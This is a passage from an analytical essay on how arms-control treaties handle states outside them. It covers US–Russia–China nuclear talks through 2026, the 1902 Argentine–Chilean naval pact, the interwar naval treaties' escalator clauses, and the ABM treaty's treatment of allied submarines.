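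By the end of the month the administration had changed course. On 30 July Trump called China "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia and said that he would make a deal with Moscow first, after which they would "go to China together". Much the same reasoning had made New START a two-country treaty. *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Billingslea described the proposed agreement in August. The United States and Russia would keep the limits on their strategic weapons and also hold their total number of warheads steady. The agreement would be a political commitment, and China would be "expected to join" it later.

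Even without China, Washington and Moscow failed to reach a deal that year. Russia did not want to add conditions to New START. In October it proposed extending the treaty for a year, but the Americans insisted that the deal also freeze all warheads. The two governments had still not agreed when Trump left office in January 2021.

### Why China had little to gain

The administration never published a proposal for what China would have to limit or what it would receive in return. Each of the obvious options had serious drawbacks for at least one party, as the approximate figures for 2020 show.

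| Possible terms | United States and Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| All three limited to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | No new cuts | Could expand about fivefold |
| All three reduced to China's total of about 300 | Each gives up about 95% of its warheads | No change |
| All three freeze their total arsenals | Each keeps about 6,000 | Stays at about one-twentieth of either |
| All three cut their totals by half | Each keeps about 3,000 | Falls to about 150 |

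A common ceiling at New START's level would have defeated the purpose of including China, since it would have given international approval to the build-up Washington wanted to stop. A freeze would have stopped the build-up but made China's inferiority permanent. Billingslea's plan to hold total numbers steady most resembled a freeze, so China had the most reason to reject it. Only a ceiling at China's own level would have treated all three states equally without letting any of them expand, and neither Washington nor Moscow would consider it.

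Unequal limits were possible in principle. China might have accepted a ceiling of, say, 600 in exchange for American restraint on something else it feared. Fu named American missile defences in Asia and plans to put medium-range missiles there as threats to China. But Billingslea had said he did not foresee any limits on missile defence, and he told senators the United States would not restrict its options. It is hard to see what China would have gained by agreeing.

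India's difficulty had been different, because it had no limit in place and the third state was a reason to refuse one from the start. New START allowed the United States the weapons it needed against China alone, and the United States had five times as many deployed warheads as China had warheads of any kind. Washington could therefore try to bring China into the talks while the treaty was still in force.

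China refused both times, but for different reasons. In 1998 it did not want to treat India as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2020 it had no objection to the status of the United States and Russia, and Billingslea even offered it recognition as a great power, but it refused because it was much weaker than they were. States often face this difficulty when they try to bring an outsider into an arms limit. A weak outsider will not accept a limit that keeps it weak, and by the time it is strong enough that it may be willing to join, the other parties have lost the advantage they wanted the limit to protect.

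### Secrecy, and whom China is arming against

Chinese officials gave several reasons for refusing, nearly all of which involved the size of the American arsenal. Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said in June 2020 that China's forces were not "on the same order of magnitude" as those of the United States and Russia and that it was "not yet the right timing". She wanted the United States to extend New START and then make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China won't join so-called China-US-Russia arms control talks* (2020). Fu said that the United States had about 20 times as many warheads as China. *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'* (Zhou, 2020) reports that he offered to discuss strategic stability and nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and said that China would keep only a minimum deterrent and would not use nuclear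 weapons first.

The Americans replied that China was hiding a "crash" programme behind a "Great Wall of Secrecy". They were right about the secrecy, since China does not publish its warhead count. US intelligence estimates ranged from about 200 to as many as 1,000, according to The Washington Times. Fu would not discuss China's plans for its arsenal when reporters asked about them.

Still, the uncertainty does not undermine the Chinese argument about numbers, because even if the highest of those estimates had been correct, the United States would have had nearly six times as many warheads. Secrecy also helps protect a weaker nuclear power. An attacker that does not know how many missiles there are, or where they all are, cannot be sure of destroying them, so hiding missiles is partly a substitute for building more. Inspections would therefore have hurt China more than they hurt the United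 States or Russia, whose forces were large enough to survive an attack even if the other side had counted most of them.

China's later conduct supports the American charge better than any evidence available in 2020. China was estimated to have about 320 warheads at the time, and SIPRI's figure for January 2026 was 620. Trump's prediction that China would at least double its stockpile in a decade has nearly come true in six years. A government planning such an expansion had a reason to avoid the talks besides the disparity it cited in public.

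The size of the increase in China's arsenal depends on the starting figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports a tripling, from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. From a starting figure of 320, the arsenal has not quite doubled. The pace is also uncertain. Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, cites a SIPRI estimate of about 100 new warheads a year since 2023, but SIPRI's figures rose by only 20 during 2025. That one smaller rise might mean that the build-up is slowing, or only that outsiders found less evidence of it. The Pentagon still projected in 2025 that China would have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

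American officials have also accused China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. In August 2026 the United States and several other countries complained at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, about missile tests in the Pacific without the usual advance notice, apparently referring to a Chinese test of a submarine-launched missile. A Chinese spokesperson called the complaint politically motivated, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026).

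If China were also arming against Russia or India, American cuts alone might not persuade it to accept a limit. There is little public evidence that either country determines the size of China's arsenal. Chinese officials talk almost entirely about the United States, and Zhao Tong's paper for the Brookings project ranked American weapons first among China's worries. India's arsenal is far smaller than China's, so a Chinese force large enough to deter the United States should be large enough to deter India.

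Russia is a harder case because it has more warheads than any other country. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and a cautious Chinese planner might not assume that today's friendship will last. Beijing would have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet about any such worry. In 2020 Fu did ask both Russia and the United States to cut their arsenals before China joined. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February 2026 that Russia was supporting China's build-up. If so, Moscow does not expect to be its target. Most likely, China builds against the United States and gets some protection against Russia from the same weapons. Deep American cuts could change that, because China would then need more weapons to deter Russia than to deter the United States.

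### The extension of 2021 and the end of the treaty

In early 2021 President Joe Biden and Putin extended New START for five years without adding China or changing its terms. China's arsenal roughly doubled before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but this growth did not force the two parties to abandon their limit straight away. China was still far below the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and either party could have left on three months' notice if China had come closer to it.

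The treaty was in trouble well before it expired, for reasons unrelated to China. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the caps anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). For the treaty's last three years, neither side could properly check whether the other was keeping its promise to respect the caps.

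In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump never accepted. On the day before the treaty expired, Rubio said it was "impossible" to have true arms control without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". A few hours after it expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated". He wanted experts to work on a new treaty. American and Russian negotiators had met in Abu Dhabi that week, and Axios reported that they had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any extension would have to be formal.

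China was clearly one reason the United States let the limits expire, but it is less clear that it was the decisive one. Fu had argued in 2020 that the demand for Chinese participation was a "ploy" to give Washington an excuse to leave. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, also thought then that the administration was behaving as if it wanted to stall until they expired. It had given up other arms control agreements, and it asked for China's participation without saying what it would give in return. In 2026 Trump also had complaints about Russian violations. A one-year extension would have carried little risk, because China could not have built anything close to 1,550 warheads in that time.

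But people who wanted to keep arms control also worried about China. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, agreed in 2020 that China should take part, although he wanted to extend New START if China would not. His position suggests that one can take the Chinese build-up seriously and still think a two-country limit is better than none.

### Two nuclear peers

In October 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, whose members were chosen by both parties, argued that the country would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China, for the first time. It said US strategy should stop assuming that forces sized to deter Russia would also be enough to deter China. The United States needed to be able to deter both at once, the commission argued, because they might attack together or one might take advantage of a US war with the other.

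The commission concluded that existing plans to modernise the arsenal were necessary but not enough. It recommended preparing to put stored warheads back on missiles, but did not say how many warheads the country needed in total. It also wanted the government to settle its strategy for facing two nuclear peers before deciding what limits to seek, whereas the usual hope is that a treaty will reduce the forces each side needs.

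Under the sizing rule, the number of warheads the United States needs depends heavily on whether it must face Russia and China "simultaneously". The figures below assume that it needs all 1,550 deployed warheads against Russia, and one more for every Chinese warhead if it must face both at once. They overstate the pressure from China because they compare American deployed warheads with China's whole stockpile.

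| China's warheads | US margin under 1,550, one rival at a time | US requirement, both at once | Shortfall under 1,550, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (about 2020) | 1,250 | 1,850 | 300 |
| 600 (about 2025) | 950 | 2,150 | 600 |
| 1,500 (hypothetical) | 50 | 3,050 | 1,500 |

If the United States expects to fight only Russia or only China at any one time, 1,550 warheads were enough in 2020, are still enough now that China has 600, and would be just enough if China had 1,500. If it must be ready to fight both at once, 1,550 was already too low when China had 300. Yet the United States agreed to that limit in 2010 and extended it in 2021, so either it did not expect to fight both at once or it did not need 1,550 warheads against Russia.

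There is some evidence for the second possibility. In 2013, after a review, President Barack Obama said the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, to about 1,030. If the United States needs that many against Russia, adding China's 300 gives 1,330, which is under the old limit. Adding 600 gives 1,630, which is slightly over, and adding 1,500 gives 2,530. On these numbers, China would have used up the room left under the limit when it passed about 520 warheads, probably in 2024. This estimate is rough because Obama's figure presumably already allowed for China's then small arsenal, and it dates from when relations with Russia were better.

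The assumption of one American warhead for each Chinese one is also open to dispute, and much of the disagreement about two peers stems from it. If the purpose of the arsenal is to destroy Chinese missiles before China can launch them, every new silo is another target and the United States needs more warheads. If the purpose is only to retaliate, the United States can rely on its submarines at sea, which China cannot easily destroy however many warheads it has. On this second view, China could grow from 300 to 1,500 warheads without the United States needing many more weapons.

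Washington would also have had time to adjust. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of returning to the higher limits in earlier treaties, as Reif and Bugos reported. Increasing the arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, a range that includes the 2,150 in the table, would have added nothing to the Pentagon's planned spending, because the United States could load more warheads onto missiles and bombers it already planned to have. The most expensive option, buying many more missiles and bombers, would have cost up to $439 billion at the start and as much as $28 billion a year after that. The United States could therefore have kept New START while China had 600 warheads and left later if it needed more. The case for leaving early is stronger if Washington believed China would reach 1,500 warheads quickly, or that loading the extra warheads would take too long in a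 crisis.

### Where the three governments stood in late 2026

The positions barely changed after the treaty expired. Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. Four days later, RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026) reported, Peskov said that Russia and the United States could not leave the British and French arsenals out of their dialogue.

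On 19 November Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a short declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) contains no limits and no plan to negotiate any. Putin admitted afterwards that it did not set ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

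The Americans had at last got China to sit down with them and the Russians, but only to discuss nuclear risks, which China had been willing to do all along. Fu had offered such talks in 2020, though he wanted Britain and France included. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, with two countries or three. He understood that China's position had not changed, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

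There were two small signs that China might be more flexible. In a statement released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. The omission may mean nothing, since Mao had repeated China's refusal only a month earlier. Trump also told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return, which he said would be hard. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports both. Trump's account is the only source for the Chinese request, and he is not always careful about such details; in 2019 he said that Beijing was eager to join the talks.

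If the request was real, it was much more modest than Fu's. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, so a cut of 2,000 would leave it with 1,700, still almost three times as many as China. But Russia has about 4,400 and would not be bound by a deal between Washington and Beijing. An American president could hardly accept those terms unless Russia also made large cuts, and Russia would then ask about Britain and France.

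A freeze by all five countries would avoid some of this. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, proposes one in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). All five would stop increasing their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiated a replacement for New START. Russia would get British and French participation, and the United States would get a halt to China's build-up. The United States now has about eight times as many warheads in total as China, down from about 20 times in 2020. Beijing would still have to accept the current ratio for as long as the freeze lasted, with no promise that the American and Russian negotiations would succeed.

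## Naval treaties and the states outside them, 1902–1938

Governments tried to limit warships decades before nuclear weapons existed, and states outside the agreements caused problems then too. Battleships seemed well suited to treaties because each navy had only a few, they took years to build and they were hard to hide. In 1902 Argentina and Chile limited their navies but made no provision for Brazil's. Between the world wars, the leading naval powers brought most of their rivals into their treaties and agreed that they could build more if a state outside the treaties did.

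### The Argentine–Chilean pact

Argentina and Chile both claimed Patagonia, and from 1887 they competed to buy warships from European shipyards. In 1898 President Julio Roca of Argentina warned Chile's envoy that his country would buy two warships for every one Chile bought, according to *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* (Garay, 2012). Chile spent part of its gold reserve on two battleships, and Argentina planned two larger ones.

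By 1902 neither Argentina nor Chile could easily borrow more. Barings, the London bank with the most business in Buenos Aires, and Rothschilds, its counterpart in Santiago, feared both governments would default. Garay writes that the banks pressed the British government to stop the warship purchases. Britain, which also had a large trade with both countries to protect, mediated a settlement that they signed on 28 May 1902.

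In their 1902 naval convention, included in the Chilean document collection *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina*, Chile and Argentina gave up the warships they had under construction. They also agreed to reduce their existing fleets to rough equivalence within a year, with Britain as arbitrator if they could not agree on how. For five years, neither would add to its navy without giving the other 18 months' notice. The convention exempted coastal fortifications and vessels used only to defend harbours, which at the time included submarines.

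The 1902 convention between Argentina and Chile dealt with other countries only by barring each party from selling surplus ships to a state that had an unsettled dispute with the other. This kept Argentina from selling its cruisers to Peru. The convention had no provision for a neighbour building a stronger navy. But in July the two governments added that each could keep the fleet it needed in its own waters, Chile in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic and the River Plate. This left each some room to arm against its other neighbours, though the text named none.

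Chile sold its two battleships to Britain, and Argentina sold two armoured cruisers to Japan and dropped its plans for battleships. In January 1903 the two states signed the *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile* to put the convention into effect. They partly disarmed one Chilean battleship and two Argentine cruisers, but left the main guns in place because Argentina had no crane that could lift the cruisers' turrets.

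The pact favoured Argentina at sea. Ventura De Marco (2023), in *Percepción de amenazas y estrategias de equilibrio*, describes the Argentine navy as the strongest in the region afterwards. In return, according to Garay, Argentina accepted that the Pacific was Chile's sphere of influence, which disappointed Peru and Bolivia, which had both hoped for Argentine help against Chile.

### Brazil's battleships

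Brazil's navy rebelled against the government twice in the 1890s and then decayed from neglect. By the end of the century, its only modern armoured ships were two small coastal-defence vessels. Exports of coffee and rubber then brought in enough money to rebuild the navy, and Brazil's Congress approved a large programme in December 1904. Its supporters wanted other countries to recognise Brazil as a power. They also wanted to counter the fleets that Argentina and Chile had built against each other. The pact had stopped those fleets from growing but had left most of the ships in service.

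Whether the pact was still in force when Brazil ordered its ships depends on which order one counts and when the five years began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May 1902 | Argentina and Chile sign the naval convention |
| 14 December 1904 | Brazil's Congress approves a programme that includes three battleships |
| 23 July 1906 | Brazil orders three small battleships from a British shipyard |
| January–February 1907 | Brazil scraps them and approves a design for much more powerful ships |
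| 17 and 30 April 1907 | British shipyards begin building the first two |
| 28 May 1907 | Five years have passed since the convention's signature |
| 17 December 1908 | Argentina's Senate approves money for battleships |
| May–July 1910 | American shipyards begin building two for Argentina |
| 25 July 1911 | Chile chooses a British design for two of its own |

The pact was still in force when Brazil ordered its ships and when the shipyards started work on them. When work began, the pact had only about a month left on the earliest possible reckoning, or a few months more if the five years ran from ratification. It had expired well before Argentina and Chile ordered their ships. Argentina moved to cancel the last months of the restrictions, but neither country built battleships in breach of them.

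The notice clause was of little use to Argentina. To free itself before the pact expired in May 1907, Argentina had to give notice before the end of November 1905. Brazil had approved its programme by then but had not ordered any battleships. By the time the threat was definite, the pact would expire before any notice could take effect.

Brazil changed its order because of HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in 1906. Older battleships carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones, while *Dreadnought* carried almost only heavy guns and was faster. Other navies copied the design, and ships of the new type became known as dreadnoughts. In November 1906 the Argentine foreign minister, Manuel Montes de Oca, said that any one of Brazil's new ships could destroy the whole Argentine and Chilean fleets. This was an exaggeration for the small battleships that Brazil had on order at the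 time, but close to the truth for the dreadnoughts that replaced them. Argentina's lead in older ships had lost most of its value, and the pact could not have prevented that loss.

Argentina's exports left through the River Plate, which a stronger Brazilian navy could blockade. In June 1908 Foreign Minister Estanislao Zeballos proposed asking Brazil to hand over one of its two unfinished dreadnoughts. If Brazil refused, Argentina would give it eight days to comply and then invade Rio de Janeiro. Newspapers learned of the plan, and Zeballos had to resign. Argentina later offered to buy one of the ships, and after Brazil declined, the Senate voted 49 to 13 for a naval programme costing about £14 million. The contract for Argentina's two dreadnoughts included an option on a third in case Brazil went ahead with its third.

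Chile had no similar quarrel with Brazil. It ordered two dreadnoughts mainly because Argentina had done so, though it was also concerned about Peru. Like Pakistan in the invented warhead example, Chile needed more ships because its rival was arming against a third state. The First World War ended the race by cutting off the supply of ships from Europe.

### How far Brazil was to blame

Most historians of the South American race start with Brazil's order. Erhart, in *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'*, calls Brazil the first mover and emphasises its desire for prestige. Ventura De Marco argues that Brazil upset a regional balance and that Argentina copied its purchase to restore that balance. Argentina's offer to buy one of the Brazilian ships fits this account, because the sale would have left each country with one.

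Others give Argentina more of the responsibility. Saiani and Grejo (2017) write in *O despertar da rivalidade* that Brazil's programme set off the crisis between Brazil and Argentina, and that the appointment of Zeballos in 1906 made it worse. Garay complains that Argentine and Chilean historians have usually described the race of the 1890s as if Brazil did not exist. He treats that race and the later one between Argentina and Brazil as a single regional competition, in which all three governments believed that a strong navy would raise their standing in the world. In his view, Argentina used this competition first against Chile and then to obstruct Brazil's rise. If he is right, the 1902 pact between Argentina and Chile paused a contest that also included Brazil, which had not agreed to the pact.

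The text of the naval convention gives some support to the idea that it was a pause. Its first article stopped new purchases only "por ahora" ("for now"). The general arbitration treaty that Argentina and Chile signed the same day ran for ten years and renewed automatically unless one of them objected, but the naval convention had no such provision. Both countries had run out of credit, so they would probably have bought fewer ships for some years even without an agreement. They might have started again once their finances recovered.

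Brazil's naval buildup made Argentina very unlikely to renew the limits in 1907, though it is too much to say that Brazil broke the pact. The buildup also largely explains why Argentina then spent so much and bought dreadnoughts. Brazil wanted a modern navy for its own reasons, not because of the pact, and it could probably have passed Argentina and Chile even if they had kept buying older types of ship.

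The settlement between Argentina and Chile also outlasted the limit on their ships. Lacoste, in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, credits the pacts with opening a century of peace between the two countries. He notes that the followers of Roca and Bartolomé Mitre, another former president, refused Zeballos the money he wanted for arms against Brazil in 1908. The race had real opponents in Buenos Aires, but they delayed the purchase by only a few months. When Argentina and Chile bought dreadnoughts, they did not return to the near-war of 1901, because British arbitration had by then settled their dispute over Patagonia.

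### The Washington ratios

The interwar treaties started with more countries. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning large battleships, and none of them wanted to bear the cost. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, which limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

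| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the parties would build none for ten years, with a few exceptions. They had few outside navies to worry about. The Treaty of Versailles had already reduced Germany to a handful of old battleships, and the Soviet navy was in poor condition.

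Including all five major naval powers in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did not solve the problem of sizing their fleets, because each had different rivals. Japan measured its navy against the American one and wanted 70% of American tonnage. The Americans replied that they had two oceans to defend. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific. They would have needed such bases to fight Japan.

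Britain had interests in both Europe and Asia. If it had sent enough ships east to match Japan's 315,000 tons, it would have had 210,000 left at home. That was more than either France or Italy had, but much less than their combined tonnage. Britain could accept this in 1922 because it did not expect to fight all three. France had a similar complaint about Italy. Its navy had to cover the Atlantic as well as the Mediterranean, so if the two fleets were equal overall, Italy's would be stronger in the Mediterranean.

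The treaty did not let a party build more in response to an outsider. A party that thought its security had changed could ask for a conference, and a party at war could suspend its obligations. Otherwise it had to wait until the treaty could be ended. After about 14 years, any party could end it by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which surveys the exit terms of older treaties as possible models for an AI agreement. The treaty could end no earlier than the end of 1936, and one country's notice ended it for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

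### France, Italy and the escalator clause of 1930

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to negotiate limits, but France and Italy refused to take part. The talks failed because the Americans and the British could not agree on how many cruisers Britain needed.

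All five met again in London in 1930. Italy insisted on the same tonnage as France, and said it would accept a very low figure if France did too. France refused for the same reason it had disliked equality in 1922, and because it had colonies to protect. It offered to accept less tonnage if Britain and the United States would guarantee its security, but neither would make a firm commitment. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty, including a further delay in building battleships, but not Part III, which limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the other three.

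This meant Britain would be limiting the ships that protected its trade while two European navies remained free to build ships that could attack that trade. Article 21, later known as the escalator clause, addressed this problem in three steps.

1. One of the three parties decides that new construction by a country outside Part III has materially affected its security.
2. It tells the other two how much more tonnage it needs, in which class of ship and why. It is then entitled to build that much, without their consent.
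3. The other two become entitled to a proportionate increase in the same class, and all three consult.

The limits on destroyers were 150,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 105,500 for Japan. If Britain decided it needed 15,000 tons (10%) more because of French submarines, the United States could also add 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550. The ratios among the three would stay the same, which mattered a great deal to Japan and the United States. But those two countries would be allowed a total of 25,550 more tons of destroyers because of a French programme that threatened neither.

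Letting only Britain build more would have kept the total lower, but it would also have given Britain a reason to exaggerate the French threat, since it could have used the additional ships against anyone. Under Article 21, Britain had to weigh the tonnage it would gain against the tonnage the other two would gain.

In 1936, the treaty's last year, Britain invoked the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap, though the clause allowed much more. France and Italy had been free for more than five years to build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked. The three-country limit survived because neither had the money to build enough to threaten it, and both were building mainly against each other.

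### Germany's 35%

By 1935 Germany was openly rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain expected it to build a large navy with or without an agreement. In an exchange of notes with Britain on 18 June, Germany agreed to limit its navy permanently to 35% of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Britain did not consult France, although the agreement in effect released Germany from limits that France had helped to impose.

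In the notes, Germany promised to keep to 35% in all circumstances, whatever France, the Soviet Union or any other power built. If exceptional construction elsewhere violently upset the general balance of naval forces, Germany could ask Britain to examine the new situation with it, but it gained no automatic right to exceed that percentage. On paper, this was a much stronger commitment than the one in Article 21.

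The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of British and Commonwealth tonnage, so British building against Japan also raised the German limit. British and Commonwealth tonnage was then about 1.2 million, which allowed Germany about 420,000 tons. If Britain built another 100,000 tons to face Japan, Germany could add 35,000 tons in Europe. Britain would then have to build still more to match Japan while keeping a given lead over Germany. A fixed ceiling would have avoided this, but Germany would have had less reason to accept one if Britain had remained free to expand.

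Japan was also a large part of why Britain signed. If Britain knew the maximum size of the German fleet, it could work out how many ships it had to keep at home and how many it could send to Asia. Its margin was becoming much smaller. Britain's Washington limit was 525,000 tons of capital ships, so 35% would give Germany about 184,000. Together with Italy's 175,000 and Japan's 315,000, that made 674,000 tons, or 149,000 more than Britain's total. Britain could still match Japan and either one of the others, but with no more than 35,000 tons to spare. In 1937 its military chiefs warned that they could not foresee being strong enough to fight all three at once.

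A separate rule allowed Germany up to 45% of British submarine tonnage, or full equality if Germany decided that circumstances required it and first gave Britain notice and discussed the matter. Germany claimed equality in December 1938. In April 1939, after Britain had promised to defend Poland, Hitler renounced the whole agreement. The German navy as a whole was still well below the 35% limit. Germany left because it was preparing for a war likely to include Britain, not because a third state's ships had made it need more tonnage than the limit allowed.

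### The clause of 1936 and its use against Japan

When the naval powers met in London again in December 1935, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies. It objected that the old ratios made its inferiority permanent, as a freeze on warheads would have done to China in 2020. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that equality would let Japan dominate the western Pacific because their own fleets had to be spread across several places. Japan left the conference in January 1936. Italy took part but did not sign the resulting treaty because it was angry about the sanctions over its invasion of Ethiopia.

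The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. It dropped limits on total tonnage, which no country would accept while Japan was free to build, and instead limited the size and guns of individual ships. Battleships could still be no larger than 35,000 tons. Each country also had to tell the others every year what it planned to build.

The treaty had two provisions for states outside it. The first lowered the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but only if Japan and Italy also agreed by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit went back to 16. The United States had time to give its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain needed its new ships quickly and had ordered 14-inch guns for them without waiting for Japan's decision, so it ended up with smaller guns than the treaty allowed.

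The second was Article 25, a new escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, any party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. That party first had to tell the others exactly what it intended and why. They would then all consult for up to three months and try to keep the departures small. Unlike the 1930 clause, Article 25 had no rule for sharing out the increase, because there were no longer any ratios to preserve.

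Japan kept its warship construction secret, so persistent reports that it was building very large battleships were hard to verify. On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French governments asked Japan for an assurance that it would stay within the treaty's limits, and said they would otherwise have to assume it was exceeding them. Japan refused a week later, arguing that exchanging information would be unfair without an agreement on the total size of each navy. At the end of March the United States and Britain announced that they would use Article 25, and on 30 June all three parties signed a protocol that raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons.

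The reports that Japan was exceeding the old limit were correct, though few people outside Japan imagined by how much. In November 1937 it had begun building *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The new limit was far below the size of the ships that had prompted it. The three governments had based the 45,000-ton figure on rumours and on what they themselves wanted to build.

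### What the clauses achieved

The escalator clause allowed the parties to respond to Japan without abandoning the rest of the treaty. They kept exchanging their building plans, and cruisers remained limited to 8,000 tons. Britain said it did not intend to build battleships above 40,000 tons for the time being. France said it would keep its battleships at 35,000 tons as long as no other country in continental Europe went higher, since its rivals were Germany and Italy and it did not need to match Japan. A withdrawal clause like those in later nuclear treaties would have let each party choose only between the old limit and no limit.

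In July 1937 Britain also extended the rules on ship size through separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government would not accept the same obligations in the Pacific while Japan was free of them, so its agreement exempted ships in the Far East. Japan had therefore weakened the Anglo-Soviet agreement as well as the treaty it had refused to sign.

The treaty did not restrain Japan. Japan knew that the signatories would not exceed 35,000 tons unless they found out that it had, which gave it a reason to build in secret. The clause that let them respond reduced the disadvantage of being caught behind but could not remove it. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941. The United States began building the first of its 45,000-ton battleships in June 1940, more than two years after Japan had started *Yamato*, and completed it in 1943. The treaty did not cause all of that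 delay, because design and funding also took time.

The clauses also did not protect against cheating by a country that had accepted the limits. Germany declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it actually displaced nearly 42,000. If Britain had known, it could have demanded compliance or ended its agreement with Germany, but it could not have invoked Article 25, which applied only to countries that had not accepted the limits.

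The escalator clauses had a modest purpose, which was to keep an outside state from forcing the parties to choose between the treaty and their security. They achieved this in 1938, and it would be unfair to judge them only by the war that followed, which a limit on battleships could hardly have prevented. But the limit was no longer a size the parties had chosen for its own sake. They raised it by 10,000 tons because of Japan, which had not agreed to it, and could have raised it again if they had learned the true size of *Yamato*. Britain laid down two 40,000-ton battleships in the summer of 1939, but stopped work on them when the war began and it needed other ships more urgently.

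## The ABM and INF treaties: two limits that held for decades and then ended

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms control treaties during the Cold War that each lasted about thirty years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited nearly all defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons throughout and joined neither treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, officially because of missiles in countries other than Russia. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, officially because of Russian cheating, although President Trump also complained about China.

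### Allied submarines in the agreement of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, along with an Interim Agreement that froze the two countries' long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union more missile submarines than the United States. Nine days earlier, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, had explained part of the difference by pointing out that America's NATO allies also had missile submarines.

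The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) includes his statement with the treaty text. In it, he accepted up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its allies together. Subtracting the 41 American submarines and their 656 launchers leaves nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies, which matches Britain's four submarines and the five that France had built or planned, with 16 launchers each.

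| | Missile submarines | Launchers on them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1972 | 41 | 656 |
| Britain and France, by subtraction | 9 | 144 |
| Soviet figure for the United States and its allies | 50 | 800 |
| Most the agreement allowed the United States | 44 | 710 |
| Most the agreement allowed the Soviet Union | 62 | 950 |

Semenov said that if the allies came to have more submarines than they had in service or under construction at the signing, the Soviet Union would have the right to "a corresponding increase". This would have worked like the escalator clauses in the naval treaties, except that only Moscow could have used it. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that his government did not accept this argument. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing, so the two countries entered the agreement without settling whether allied forces counted.

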